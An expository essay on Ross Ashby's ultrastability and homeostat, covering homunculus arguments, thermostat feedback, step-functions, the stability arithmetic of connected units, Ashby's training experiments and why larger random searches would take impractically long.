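# Ashby's ultrastability and whether an intelligent whole needs an intelligent part

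## The problem of adaptive behaviour from parts that understand nothing

An ultrastable system changes its own internal settings whenever its behaviour reaches certain critical conditions, and keeps changing them until it reaches settings under which those conditions no longer arise. Ross Ashby made ultrastability the central idea of *Design for a Brain* (1952), where he used it to explain how an animal can learn to act well in its surroundings if its brain is a machine. The idea also bears on the more general question of whether a whole that behaves intelligently must have an intelligent part, which Ashby thought it need not.

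Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to his *Autobiography* (1972), he spent about three decades in British medical posts before becoming a professor at the University of Illinois in 1961. He kept a journal of his ideas from 1928, when he was a medical student, until his death. It runs to 7,189 pages in 25 volumes, according to ashby.info's *Journal of W. Ross Ashby*.

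### The kitten and the engine-driver

When Ashby wrote, two sets of findings about the brain seemed to conflict. Physiologists had found that the brain depends on chemical reactions and intact anatomical paths, much as a machine depends on fuel and wiring. Psychologists had found that animals and people behave in ways that everyone calls purposeful or intelligent. Some researchers declared these findings incompatible. Ashby accepted both and asked what kind of mechanism would satisfy them. In a lecture on Ashby's book half a century later, Di Paolo (2006) called the resulting framework abstract and short on detail about the underlying mechanisms, but still thoroughly relevant.

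Ashby set reflexes aside because physiologists saw no difficulty of principle in explaining them. Coughing, for example, works well because natural selection removed the animals that coughed badly. Learned behaviour is harder to explain. A trainer can teach a dog to salivate at the sound of a bell and later teach it not to, so the response cannot come from an inborn circuit with fixed properties. The genes also could not specify the wiring in detail. Ashby put the human totals at about 50,000 genes and 10 billion neurons, and modern estimates, with fewer genes and more neurons, widen the gap. He concluded that the genes must supply a small number of fixed rules whose application varies with circumstances, as the few rules of chess govern an endless variety of games.

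Ashby's standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, dab at them with a paw, or crouch and stalk them. Once grown, it sits where the heat is moderate, moves nearer when the fire burns low, and jumps away when a hot coal falls out. Ashby wanted to explain what changes inside the animal when it learns, and why the change usually improves its behaviour when a change in such a complex machine could easily make it worse. He did not think the brain's ample supply of energy was the answer, since a car with a full tank and no driver will destroy itself sooner in motion than at rest.

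Ashby's engine-driver sees a signal while his hand is on the throttle. If the light is red, excitation from the retina must reach the muscles that close the throttle; if it is green, the muscles that open it. The neurons in between "can form no conception of 'red', 'green', 'train', 'signal', or 'accident'", yet the train runs safely. Similarly, a dog that learns to salivate for food gains a lubricant for chewing, but its neurons receive their own food in solution, and nothing they do corresponds to chewing. Ashby argued that even a neuron with every property of a living organism would still be badly equipped to improve the animal's behaviour.

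If one chain of nerve cells joined red to closing the throttle and a separate chain joined green to opening it, the driver would respond correctly from only one side of the cab. When the driver crosses to the other side, the bend of the elbow that used to close the throttle opens it. A local event in the nervous system that was right is now wrong, although the event itself has not changed.

Chewing is the clearest example. The tongue has to push food between the teeth without being bitten. If it moves towards the teeth while the jaws are opening, it puts food where the next bite will fall, but if it does so while they are closing, the animal bites itself. Drawing the tongue back is safe while the jaws close but useless while they open. Whether a movement of the tongue is correct therefore depends on what the jaws are doing, and vice versa. This makes it hard to build an artificial brain in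 the obvious way, by specifying the correct properties of each part and then assembling the parts, because the parts have no correct properties on their own. Ashby inferred that the machine would have to co-ordinate itself.

The argument shows that neither the tongue's movement nor the jaw's is correct on its own, but it doesn't rule out a third part that keeps track of both. A controller that receives signals from each could store the right pairings. Whether the brain contains one is a question for anatomy and experiment. The problem arises when someone explains the controller's success by saying that it understands chewing.

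### Inner agents and intelligent parts

A homunculus, Latin for "little man", is a supposed inner agent whose intelligence accounts for the intelligence of the whole. If one sat in the engine-driver's head, it would watch the signal through his eyes, recognise red, and order the throttle closed. This would not explain the driver's skill, because the little man would already have the abilities that needed explaining. Explaining his abilities by a smaller man inside him would lead to an infinite regress. *Homunculi, the Mereological Fallacy and Crypto-Dualism* (2014) reports that the philosopher Anthony Kenny treated the appeal to a homunculus as the most naive version of a wider mistake, in which people apply to a brain words that belong to a whole human being and then draw conclusions from doing so. The homunculus objection is that an inner intelligent agent explains nothing while its own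 intelligence goes unexplained. The objection does not prove that no such agent exists, and philosophers have answered the regress in several ways. Sober, for example, resists the idea that clever homunculi can be ruled out before there is any evidence.

The answer depends largely, then, on what "an intelligent part" means. It can mean a component that understands the task (in the engine-driver's case, that a red light means danger on the line). It can mean a component that chooses among several possible actions by comparing them. Or it can mean a component that holds a model of the surroundings or a plan of the steps to come.

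A part can have any of these abilities without the others. A printed railway timetable holds a plan but doesn't choose or understand anything. A program that accepts the highest bid in an auction chooses between options but has no model of the goods on sale. The regress is a problem mainly for explanations that appeal to understanding. A map inside a machine is no more mysterious than a map on a wall, provided that whatever reads it is not mysterious either. A system may therefore contain many models and processes that compare moves even if none of its parts understands anything, and finding one of them does not show that there is a little man inside.

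### The vocabulary of a heated room

Ashby wanted terms that would apply to both animals and apparatus, and a room with a thermostat illustrates them. A variable is a measurable quantity with a definite value at every instant, anything a pointer on a dial could show. Here the variables are the room's temperature and the heater's output. A system is the list of variables an observer has chosen to watch, and its state is the set of their values at one moment. Quantities not on the list, such as the thermostat setting and the outdoor temperature, are parameters. If the observer has listed enough variables and the parameters stay fixed, the system follows one definite path from each state, and the set of these paths is its field. Changing a parameter that affects the system changes the field, so a room at the same temperature as before now follows a different path.

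Feedback exists where cause and effect run in a circle: the temperature of the room governs the heater, and the heater alters the temperature of the room. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a modern restatement of classical cybernetics, gives the rule as

u = K(r − y)

where y is the measured output, r the reference value, K the strength of the response and u the correction.

A heater set to 20 °C might give 500 watts for each degree the room is below that setting, while the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is above the outdoor temperature. If it is 8 °C outdoors, the room's temperature rests at 18 °C, where the heater gives 1,000 watts and the room loses 1,000. At 17 °C the heater gives 1,500 watts and the room loses 900, so the room warms. At 19 °C the heater gives 500 watts and the room loses 1,100, so the room cools. If the outdoor temperature drops to 2 °C, the resting point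 moves to 17 °C.

If one connection is reversed, the heater gives 500 watts for each degree *above* the setting. Gain and loss still balance at 23 °C, but any disturbance upsets the balance. At 24 °C the heater gives 2,000 watts and the room loses only 1,600, so the room keeps getting hotter. At 22 °C the heater gives 1,000 watts against a loss of 1,400, and the room cools to the outdoor temperature.

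Ashby's definition of stability covers both cases. The observer chooses a region of states, and a path that starts in the region is stable if it never leaves. If a thermostat is set at 37 °C and pushed to 40 °C, one might safely predict that the temperature will stay between 36 °C and 40 °C. If a component is reversed, Ashby remarked, one cannot name a limit without considering new factors such as the melting point of the solder.

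Every component of the reversed thermostat is as sound as before, which is why Ashby attributed stability to the whole system and not to any part. He listed six effects in a gas thermostat, including how the capsule responds to heat, how the lever moves the tap, and how the flame warms the capsule. A designer can settle five of them and still not know whether the device will be stable, because that depends on how the sixth relates to the rest. Two stable systems can form an unstable whole when joined, and two unstable systems can form a stable one. The case is the same as that of the tongue and teeth, except that here stability can be calculated.

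Stable systems also look purposeful. Ashby described an anti-aircraft gun that is steered by radar echoes from the target and from its own bursting shells, and that uses each miss to improve the next shot. He wrote that nobody could distinguish it from a gun with a human crew by its behaviour alone. He also imagined an observer who sees a variable return to its resting value by a roundabout route, past some obstruction in the machine, and credits that variable with foresight. The route follows from the construction of the whole machine, so the observer has attributed a feature of the field to one part.

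Some of Ashby's claims about stability went too far. The second edition of his book states that all isolated systems of this kind go to equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi, who admires the book, objects in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that some chaotic systems wander over nearly all the states open to them. He would rewrite the essential parts in modern terms, replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor". The point about thermostats does not depend on the claim about all isolated systems.

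Homeostasis is the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the way a living body holds its internal conditions steady. In one of Ashby's examples, blood glucose should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls, adrenaline makes the liver release glucose and the appetite grows. When it rises too far, insulin makes the liver remove glucose from the blood, the muscles and skin take up more, and the kidneys excrete some of the excess. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for such quantities, which must stay within limits if the organism is to survive, and defined adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps them there. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* expresses this as a requirement that the state x(t) remain inside a viable region Ω at all times, which is Ashby's definition of stability with survival as the boundary. The grown cat by the fire meets this condition for its skin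 temperature, but the kitten does not. The definition does not refer to nerves, and *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) draws on it to argue that adaptation and memory can arise without them.

Ashby's notion of adaptation captures only a small part of what it means to do well. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was the better adapted of the two. He admitted that the question has no easy answer and said he was dealing primarily with simpler creatures, though he thought some human activities fitted too. If geometry counts as intelligence, his account of adaptation could be right and still leave most of Archimedes' intelligence unexplained.

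### Purpose and consciousness

Ashby did not explain behaviour by its purpose. He assumed that an animal or a machine acts as it does because its physical and chemical nature at that moment allows nothing else. Saying that the cat moves back from the fire because it will be better off there would be circular, since he wanted to explain why behaviour appears to aim at a benefit. He also used psychological terms only where he could show their objective counterpart in a non-living system, which excludes any appeal to a homunculus.

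Ashby also left out consciousness, partly because he thought adaptive learning does not need its direct intervention. His example was a cyclist who wants to turn left and must first turn the front wheel to the right, or he will fall outwards. Every practised cyclist does this, and many remain unaware of it after hundreds of turns. One skill can hardly settle the matter for all learning, but Ashby's main reason was that science deals only with what one person can demonstrate to another, and nobody had found a way to demonstrate an experience. He still held that a person's own awareness is more certain to that person than any other fact.

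His question therefore concerns behaviour, not whether the cat feels the warmth. On his terms, a part could count as understanding its task only because of something an observer could detect.

Under these restrictions, the puzzle of the kitten becomes one about machinery. An ordinary thermostat is stable because a designer arranged its parts. Ashby asked what sort of thermostat could start as a random assembly and rearrange its own parts until it held the temperature steady. He built a machine called the homeostat to answer this question.

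## The homeostat: four connected units that find their own stability

The reversed thermostat needs only one addition to correct itself. Suppose an electrician fits a switch that connects the heater correctly in one position and in reverse in the other, and that changes position whenever the room goes above 30 °C or below 12 °C. With the heater in reverse and the room at 24 °C, the room gets hotter, as before. At 30 °C the switch moves, the heater goes off because the room is above its setting, and the room cools to its old resting point of 18 °C. If the room had started at 22 °C, it would have cooled to 12 °C, the switch would have moved, and the room would have warmed to the same 18 °C. In both cases the switch ends up in the right position, although it holds no information about which position that is.

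### How an ultrastable system rejects a field

The switch is a step-function, a variable that holds one value for a time and then jumps to another. Ashby's examples include a fuse, whose resistance jumps when it blows, and a strand of elastic, whose pull drops to zero when it snaps. The quantities the observer is watching, such as the room's temperature, are the main variables. The position of the switch determines the field of the main variables, so the field changes when the switch moves.

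The field in turn determines whether the system reaches a critical state, where a step-function jumps and changes the field. In the room, the critical states are 12 °C and 30 °C. If the new field also leads to a critical state, the field changes again. The changes stop only at a terminal field, one that does not lead the system from its current state to a critical state. An ultrastable system thus rejects some fields and keeps others, though nothing in it compares fields or recognises a good one.

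A two-position switch can undo only one fault. Ashby's definition requires enough step-function values that the supply will not run out, and relatively few step-functions can provide them. Ten two-valued step-functions give over a thousand fields, and twenty give over a million. He calculated that a man who used up ten fields a second continuously for seventy years, without repeating one, would need only thirty-five such step-functions.

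Ashby illustrated the process with two main variables and a ring of critical states around the region where they should stay. The first two fields carry the system out to the ring and are replaced. The third contains a resting point, but the path from the system's present position misses it and leads outwards, so this field is replaced too. The fourth field leads inwards, and the system comes to rest. The process tests a field only along the path the system happens to follow, so it can discard a field that would have worked from a different starting position.

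The system can also keep a poor field. A field might have a resting point that only a single path reaches, and if the system lies on that path, the field is terminal until something knocks the system off it. Ashby showed that repeated random knocks reduce this problem because they remove fragile fields more often than sturdy ones. Suppose that half the terminal fields a system meets withstand 90 per cent of knocks and the other half withstand 50 per cent. The sturdier fields last for ten knocks on average and the others for two, so in the long run the system spends five-sixths of its time in the sturdier ones.

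An observer who could see the room's thermometer but not the switch would see the room behave in one regular way and then, for no visible reason, in another. Ashby (1947) had already analysed systems in which one variable can take only two values, using the conductivity across an electric switch as his example. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* credits that paper with the first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print. In the book, Ashby used the same point to settle a dispute between those who held that living things are strictly determinate and those who held that they can change spontaneously. He argued that both could be right if the first group meant the whole system and the second meant only the main variables.

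### The machine

The homeostat dates from the 1940s, according to the *Homeostat* entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The main variables are the four magnets' angles from their central positions. Each magnet has a trough of water in front of it, with an electrode at either end, so the voltage varies along the trough. A wire on the magnet dips into the water and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. A valve turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's angle.

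Each unit sends its current to the other three and can also feed it back to itself. The incoming currents pass through coils around the magnet, and their sum determines how hard the magnet turns and in which direction. On its way to a coil, each current goes through a commutator, which sets its sign, and a potentiometer, which sets the fraction that gets through. The sixteen connections therefore have thirty-two controls. When the machine is on, every magnet moves the others, and their movements alter the currents that move it. At some settings the magnets go to the centre and resist being pushed away. At other settings they swing outwards faster and faster. The water also supplies friction. According to Ashby's equations, the magnets would not settle at any setting without it.

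With its commutators and potentiometers set by hand, the homeostat is an ordinary machine with many knobs. To make it ultrastable, Ashby instead passed a current in each unit through similar components mounted on a uniselector, a type of rotary switch used in telephone exchanges. Each unit has one uniselector with 25 positions, and Ashby took the values at these positions from a published table of random numbers. The four uniselectors together give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a unit's magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, the unit's output becomes strong enough to close a relay. While the relay stays closed, the uniselector steps to a new position at regular intervals.

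The interval between the uniselector's moves must be long enough to test each new position. In a good position, the magnet starts to return, but if it isn't back inside the limit before the next move, the uniselector will leave that position.

Ashby described the homeostat in 1952 as an objective and independent test of his reasoning. *The Homeostat*, the corresponding chapter of the 1960 edition, gives it the more modest purpose of displaying properties of ultrastable systems that would interest physiologists and psychologists. The later description seems more accurate. It follows logically that a machine satisfying the definition of an ultrastable system will reject unstable fields. The homeostat could show that magnets, water and relays satisfy the definition closely enough, and that stable settings are common enough among random ones for the search to end within the time an observer can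 watch.

### How often a random setting works

How common they are is a question of arithmetic. Take a single unit that feeds back only to itself, and let x be the angle of its magnet. Its behaviour is approximately

dx/dt = ax

where a is the strength and sign of the connection. If a is positive, the deviation grows exponentially. With a = 0.5 per second, a magnet that starts 5 degrees from the centre reaches 45 degrees in about 4.4 seconds. If the uniselector then moves to a position where a = −0.5, the magnet returns to 5 degrees in the same time and continues towards the centre. Ashby's random values lay evenly between −1 and +1, so about half of them are negative and a random setting works half the time.

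For two connected units the equations are

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂

dx₂/dt = a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂

where a₁₂ is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and so on. The solutions are built from two exponentials, e^(λ₁t) and e^(λ₂t). The sum λ₁ + λ₂ equals a₁₁ + a₂₂, which mathematicians call the trace, and the product λ₁λ₂ equals a₁₁a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁, the determinant. Both exponentials die away only if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive.

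Suppose a₁₁ = −0.5 and a₂₂ = −0.2, so that each unit would be stable alone, and let a₁₂ = 0.8 and a₂₁ = 0.6. The determinant is 0.10 − 0.48 = −0.38, and the pair is unstable because each magnet pushes the other further in the direction it is already moving. If a₁₂ changes to −0.8, the determinant becomes 0.58 and the pair is stable. If a₂₁ then changes to −0.6, the pair is unstable again. Whether a₂₁ = 0.6 gives a stable pair therefore depends on a₁₂, as in the problem of the tongue and the jaws. A stable pair can even include a unit that would be unstable alone. With a₁₁ = 0.3, a₂₂ = −0.7, a₁₂ = 0.9 and a₂₁ = −0.5, the trace is −0.4 and the determinant is 0.24, so the pair is stable.

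If all four values are random, independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the chance of stability is one in four. Reversing the signs of a₁₁ and a₁₂ reverses the sign of the determinant, and the reversed values are just as likely as the originals, so the determinant is positive half the time. Reversing all four signs leaves the determinant unchanged but reverses the sign of the trace, so half the cases with a positive determinant have a negative trace. If each unit is certain to be stable alone, the chance rises to three in four, a figure Ashby also gives.

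If each new field is stable with probability p, the search makes one trial and then, with probability 1 − p, starts over. The average number of trials E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. Ashby obtained the same result by adding up a series. One unit needs two trials on average and two units need four, though with two units about 6 per cent of searches would still be unfinished after ten trials.

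The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw. The real uniselectors step through 25 fixed positions in order, and only units whose magnets have gone too far take part, so 1/p is an approximation. It still shows that a small homeostat should succeed within a few trials, and that the wait depends on how rare stable settings are, which changes greatly as the number of units grows.

### Reversed connections and a glass fibre

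Ashby's simplest recorded run used one unit connected to itself. He pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. Then he reversed the connection by hand. The magnet moved away from the centre and passed the limit, and the uniselector moved to a position that happened to be stable, so the magnet returned to the centre. When he reversed the connection again, the uniselector went through three unstable positions before reaching a fourth that was stable. If each position has a one-half chance of being stable, one search in eight should need four or more trials, so the longer search was not unusual.

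In an experiment with two units, Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, while a uniselector controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first, when magnet 2 moved up on the chart, magnet 1 moved up too. Ashby then reversed the connection he controlled. This made the system unstable, and the first new uniselector position restored stability. Now when magnet 2 moved up, magnet 1 moved down. The machine had compensated for the reversal of one connection by reversing the other. When Ashby repeated the experiment, the uniselector had to change position three times before the same compensation appeared.

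In a run with three units in a circle, unit 1 acted on unit 2 through a uniselector, unit 2 acted on unit 3 through a connection that Ashby could reverse, and unit 3 always pushed unit 1 the opposite way to its own movement. At the start, magnets 2 and 3 both followed magnet 1, and magnet 3 then pushed magnet 1 back. This single reversal opposed any disturbance. When Ashby reversed the connection from 2 to 3, the two reversals cancelled each other, and the circle reinforced every movement. The uniselector compensated by changing until the connection from 1 to 2 was also reversed. With three reversals, the circle opposed disturbances again.

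All three experiments used faults that a designer might foresee. Ashby also tried complications that nobody had thought of until after he had built the machine. In one, he joined the two front magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. The three units in use had been stable, but the fibre made them unstable. The uniselectors then moved until the machine reached a new stable field. When Ashby gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again.

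His equations explain why. Two magnets that have to move together behave as a single variable, whose effect on itself is the sum a₁₁ + a₁₂ + a₂₁ + a₂₂. For example, two units with effects of −0.5 and −0.2 on themselves and −0.8 and −0.6 on each other are unstable when separate, as the determinant showed. When a fibre joins them, the sum is −2.1, so they are stable. Ashby wrote that the new values "took notice of" the constraint (the quotation marks are his), but no component had detected the fibre. The uniselectors simply kept moving for as long as the joined magnets passed their limits.

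### Changing the aim and training the machine

The homeostat's goal, to the extent it has one, is set by the position of its critical states. If someone moved these limits, the machine would settle on fields that kept the magnets within the new ones. Ashby also showed how to change the goal of such a system without moving its limits. Suppose an ultrastable system keeps its inputs between 0 and 10, and a device outside it measures some quantity A and sends it the value 5A − 20. The system will settle only when A is between 4 and 6. If the device sends 5A + 5 instead, the system will settle only when A is between −1 and 1. Whoever controls the device controls the goal, although the system itself is unchanged and contains no description of either goal.

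In another experiment Ashby acted as a trainer and supplied the aim himself. He joined three units and decided that whenever he moved magnet 1 and magnet 2 moved the same way, he would push magnet 3 to an extreme position. On the first test magnet 2 moved the same way, so he pushed magnet 3 past its limit, and the step-functions changed. Magnet 2 moved the same way on the second test, so he pushed magnet 3 again. On the third test magnet 2 moved the opposite way, so he left magnet 3 alone. Magnet 2 moved the opposite way again on the fourth and fifth tests.

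Ashby called the push a punishment and explained the word in terms of stability. During the experiment the trainer is part of the system, because his behaviour depends on what the magnets do and affects what they do next. When a setting produces the forbidden response, the trainer's reaction drives the system to a critical state. Punishment therefore means that this setting makes the whole system, including the trainer, unstable. This is also why the trainer must stop punishing when the right response appears, since otherwise the machine would lose the right setting too.

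Ashby chose the rule in this experiment and understood it, which the machine did not, so a sceptic might say that the intelligence was his. The experiment is indeed poor evidence that a machine could acquire a worthwhile aim without help. It is better evidence about how the machine met the aim, because during the tests Ashby's understanding contributed only a push or the absence of one, and the push carried no instruction about which connection to change or how. Ashby also distinguished between the experimenter who decides on the rules and the one who applies them, and pointed out that an obedient assistant or an automatic apparatus could do the second job. In one of his examples, a pike struck a sheet of glass every time it dashed at some minnows, so the glass applied a rule as reliably as a human trainer would.

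None of the homeostat's parts is intelligent in any of the three senses. The relay responds to the strength of a current. The uniselector steps to the next position without comparing it with the last, and its 25 random values are neither a model nor a plan. The machine does perform what may be called an outer search, a process that selects a system's settings. It has no inner search, which would compare possible actions before taking any of them, so every wrong setting produces actual wrong movements of the magnets.

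### The autopilot and the six requirements

An automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by working the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings. If the plane rolls to the right, the automatic pilot must move them to roll it to the left. Ashby imagined the ailerons connected in reverse. After a small disturbance, the automatic pilot would increase the roll and "persist in its wrong action to the very end". A homeostat in its place, with a gyroscope to detect the roll, would also increase the roll at first. But as the roll grew, the homeostat would reach a critical state and its settings would begin to change. At the first suitable setting, the plane would return to level flight. The name "ultrastable" refers to this ability to replace an unstable field with a stable one.

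Ashby went on to say that one could safely connect an ultrastable pilot to the ailerons at random. This is true only if the plane can survive the search for a stable setting. The homeostat changes its settings only when the roll reaches a critical state, and each unsuccessful setting makes the roll worse. The critical states must therefore be far enough inside the plane's limits to allow for several failures. Ashby set a similar condition for animals, whose step-functions must change before an essential variable reaches a fatal value.

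The comparison also concerns how much a designer has to specify. By Ashby's reckoning, making an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable means adjusting at least a thousand parameters correctly. An ultrastable system of the same size needs only about six specifications:

1. The animal and its environment must together form a system whose present state determines what it does next.
2. The system must be active.
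3. The species must have definite essential variables.
4. There must be step-functions.
5. The critical states of the step-functions must all be similar.
6. The critical states must bear the right relation to the limits of the essential variables.

This was Ashby's answer to the shortage of genes. A rule that holds for one step-function holds for all the others by repetition, so a large brain needs only a few more instructions than a small one. He declined to estimate how many genes the six items require, but thought there might well be enough available. He also described how natural selection could assemble such a system gradually. A mutation might give an animal a single step-function that changed when the animal was in distress and had some effect on its behaviour. If this slightly improved the animal's chance of survival, a second mutation could then add another step-function.

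The six-item list understates the work involved. Essential variables need some means of detecting when they are in danger, and an animal needs such a means for each of them. The list also gives the designer fewer instructions to write, but the finished system then has to find a stable field by trial, whereas the thousand adjustments specify a system that already has one.

### A separate loop through the essential variables

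In the homeostat, the angle of each magnet is part of the behaviour, because it affects the other magnets, and it also makes the settings change when it grows too large. In an animal, the behaviour and the quantity that triggers the change are usually separate. For the kitten, that quantity is the temperature of its skin, and almost any position or movement will do if it keeps that temperature within limits.

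The second edition of *Design for a Brain* (1960) describes two feedback loops with separate roles. Its definition, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, begins with an environment and a "reacting part", the part of the organism that produces behaviour. In the primary feedback, these two affect each other continuously through the senses and muscles. A second feedback, intermittent and much slower, runs from the environment to the essential variables, and from them to the step-functions, which the second edition calls step-mechanisms. The step-mechanisms change only when an essential variable passes its limits, and their values are the parameters that determine how the reacting part responds to the environment.

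When the kitten walks towards the fire, its eyes, nerves, legs and the fire itself form the primary loop. If it gets too close, the heat of its skin passes a limit, and a second, slower loop changes the connections between its eyes and its legs. On its next approach it behaves differently. If it burns itself again, the connections change again. If it stops at a comfortable distance, the slower loop has no effect, and the connections stay as they are. The slower loop carries no information about fires or distances and sends no direct signal to the legs. Like the uniselectors, it must not act too quickly, because each way of behaving needs time to show its results.

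In 1952 Ashby described a case that shows what happens without this loop. A seven-year-old girl was healthy and normal except that she could not feel pain. When she was a year old, her arm was crooked from a fracture she had not complained about. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until she had torn the skin from her hands and knees. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. She could see the stove and move away from it, so her primary loop was intact, but the damage to her skin did not change her behaviour.

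Di Paolo criticises the framework by asking how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense the variable was essential if the animal survives. Ashby's text contains part of an answer, since it places the critical states inside the limits of survival. A cat's skin can be hot enough to change its behaviour and still be far from a fatal burn. But this means that adaptation is triggered by a warning level rather than by the danger itself, and something else, presumably natural selection, must have set that level correctly. A tasteless poison crosses no warning level, and Ashby noted that animals are typically defenceless against such poisons.

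### Whether adaptation requires step-functions

Ashby argued that an organism that adapts must be ultrastable. He gave the example of a pharmacologist who finds that a new drug slows a frog's heart throughout one day and quickens it throughout the next morning. Some variable must have changed in between, but it must have stayed constant within each period, or the results would not have been regular. The variable has therefore behaved as a step-function.

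Ashby turns this into a theorem in the book's appendix. Suppose the variables an observer is watching belong to a larger isolated system and show several fields, each of which persists for a time. While one field persists, the watched variables take the same path whenever they start from the same state. Any hidden variable that changed during this time therefore had no effect on them, so the hidden variables that do affect them must have stayed constant. When the field changes, one of these must have changed. Since it had been constant until then, it is a step-function. Ashby considered whether random events at the atomic scale might provide another explanation. He replied that they could explain an overnight change that had no cause, but not the regularity before and after it.

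The reasoning is sound, but most of the conclusion is already contained in one premise, that the fields "interchange instantaneously". If an animal's behaviour changes abruptly from one regular form to another, something in the animal must have changed abruptly too. But the theorem doesn't apply to gradual learning, such as that of someone learning to type, who may get slightly better every day for months without repeating one fixed way of behaving and then jumping to the next.

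A slow and continuous change of setting can in fact do what the uniselector does. Take the single unit again, with dx/dt = ax, but let its setting slide downwards whenever the magnet is away from the centre:

da/dt = −kx²

The quantity a² + kx² then stays constant, as one can check by differentiating it. Suppose a starts at 0.5 per second, the magnet starts 1 degree from the centre, and k is 0.0025. The connection is wrong at first, so the deviation grows, and as it grows, a falls. After about six seconds the magnet is 10 degrees out and a has reached zero. From then on a is negative and the magnet moves back, reaching 1 degree twelve seconds after the start, when a is −0.5. The unit has corrected a reversed connection without a relay, a limit or a jump.

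Ashby could have replied that the setting in the example would be a step-function to an observer who took readings over several minutes. He defined a step-function by how a variable behaves over the period the observer has chosen, and he knew that most real jumps are smooth when examined closely. His illustration was the curve x = tanh t, which is a gentle slope when plotted from t = −2 to t = 2 but looks like a sudden step from t = −40 to t = 40. The setting follows the same curve upside down.

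This rescues the theorem but makes it much less informative. Almost any lasting change looks like a step over a long enough period, so the theorem gives a physiologist no reason to look for parts of the brain that snap from one value to another. Ashby conceded that direct evidence of step-functions in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking", and he could only suggest candidates. Nerve endings might make and break contact with other cells. A ring of neurons might be either silent or fully active, because excitation would die out if it weakened on each trip round the ring and rise to a maximum if it strengthened. Di Paolo describes step-functions as one possible way for essential variables to affect an organism's settings, and says the mechanism in real organisms remains to be specified.

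Even an organism that changes abruptly is ultrastable in the sense that explains adaptation only if the changes also occur at the right times. To show that they do, Ashby added the assumption that the organism adapts by trial and error. It makes trials only when something irritates it, and each trial lasts for a finite time. The next trial is no better than the last, only different. The trials continue as long as the irritation does and stop at the first one that brings relief. This is close to a description of the homeostat. Given this assumption, the argument establishes that a system which adapts by blind trial and error must be ultrastable, but it does not settle whether all adaptation is of that kind.

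The sliding connection, for instance, does not adapt blindly, because its rule always moves a downwards, which is the right direction for a single unit. With two units, no one direction is always right. To make the determinant positive, a₂₁ has to fall when a₁₂ is positive and rise when a₁₂ is negative. A mechanism that changed a₂₁ smoothly towards a better value would therefore need information about a₁₂, a connection elsewhere in the system. The training of modern neural networks supplies information of this sort. Alternatively, the settings could change smoothly and at random whenever the magnets were too far out, and stay fixed otherwise. This would be as blind as the homeostat and would need no jumps, but it would find a stable combination only by luck, and such combinations become rarer as the number of units grows.

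## Why a larger homeostat would never finish, and Ashby's remedies

Adding more units alone would not turn the homeostat into a brain, as Ashby said in chapter 11 of *Design for a Brain*. There he listed the machine's failures and asked which of them animals share.

The failures that the homeostat shared with living brains did not trouble Ashby, because he wanted to copy the brain, not to improve on it, and a true copy should fail where the original fails. One such failure is helplessness before sudden danger. Suppose the homeostat controls a relay that releases a powerful spring when the magnets pass through one particular state, and the spring drags them away from the centre. The homeostat changes its settings only after a magnet has gone too far, so it has no way to avoid that state. Animals fall into traps for the same reason. A stalking cat moves so that its prey sees a peaceful landscape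 until the last instant, and people who poison vermin make sure that the first dose is lethal.

This is weaker evidence than Ashby took it to be. Almost any device without foresight would fall into a trap, so the shared failure does not favour ultrastability over other theories. Animals also avoid some dangers they have never met, because they have inherited a fear of them. People avoid many more because someone has warned them, but the homeostat has no means of using a warning.

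The failures that animals do not share are more serious. Each of the homeostat's settings either works completely or fails completely, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. The homeostat also keeps nothing from its earlier successes, while a child who learns what two times three is does not forget two times two. If the homeostat adapts to environment A, then to environment B, and then returns to A, it has to search again from scratch.

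Ashby found a partial remedy for this. He reversed one of the homeostat's connections by hand from time to time, so that the machine faced two environments alternately. A setting that suited only one of them lasted only until the next reversal. The second uniselector position happened to suit both, and the machine kept it. A snake's way of moving is a natural example, since it works in both undergrowth and water.

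But settings that suit two environments are uncommon, and settings that suit many are far rarer. If one setting in ten suits any given environment, and the chances are independent, then one in a hundred suits two environments and one in 10ᴺ suits N. Suppose the search takes one second for one environment. It then takes 100 seconds for three environments and 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 3.2 billion centuries, for twenty.

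### A thousand variables

A single environment with many variables causes the same trouble. To show this, Ashby supposed that each of N variables has a chance p of becoming stable in any one second, and compared three arrangements.

If all N variables have to succeed in the same second, the chance of success is pᴺ and the average wait is

T₁ = 1/pᴺ

If the variables succeed one after another, and each keeps its success while the next one tries, each takes 1/p seconds on average, so

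T₂ = N/p

If they all try at once and each keeps its success regardless of the others, the wait T₃ is much shorter still, which Ashby put at roughly 1/p.

He took N = 1,000 and p = ½. T₁ is then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. T₂ is 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. T₃ is about 11 seconds, because around half of the remaining variables succeed each second, leaving about 500 after one second, 250 after two, and one after ten.

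The 1954 printing gives "about 8 minutes" for T₂ and about half a second for T₃. Both figures seem to come from multiplying by p instead of dividing by it, since half of 1,000 seconds is a little over 8 minutes. Even the correct value of 1/p for T₃, two seconds, is only the average for a single variable, and the whole set takes as long as its slowest variable.

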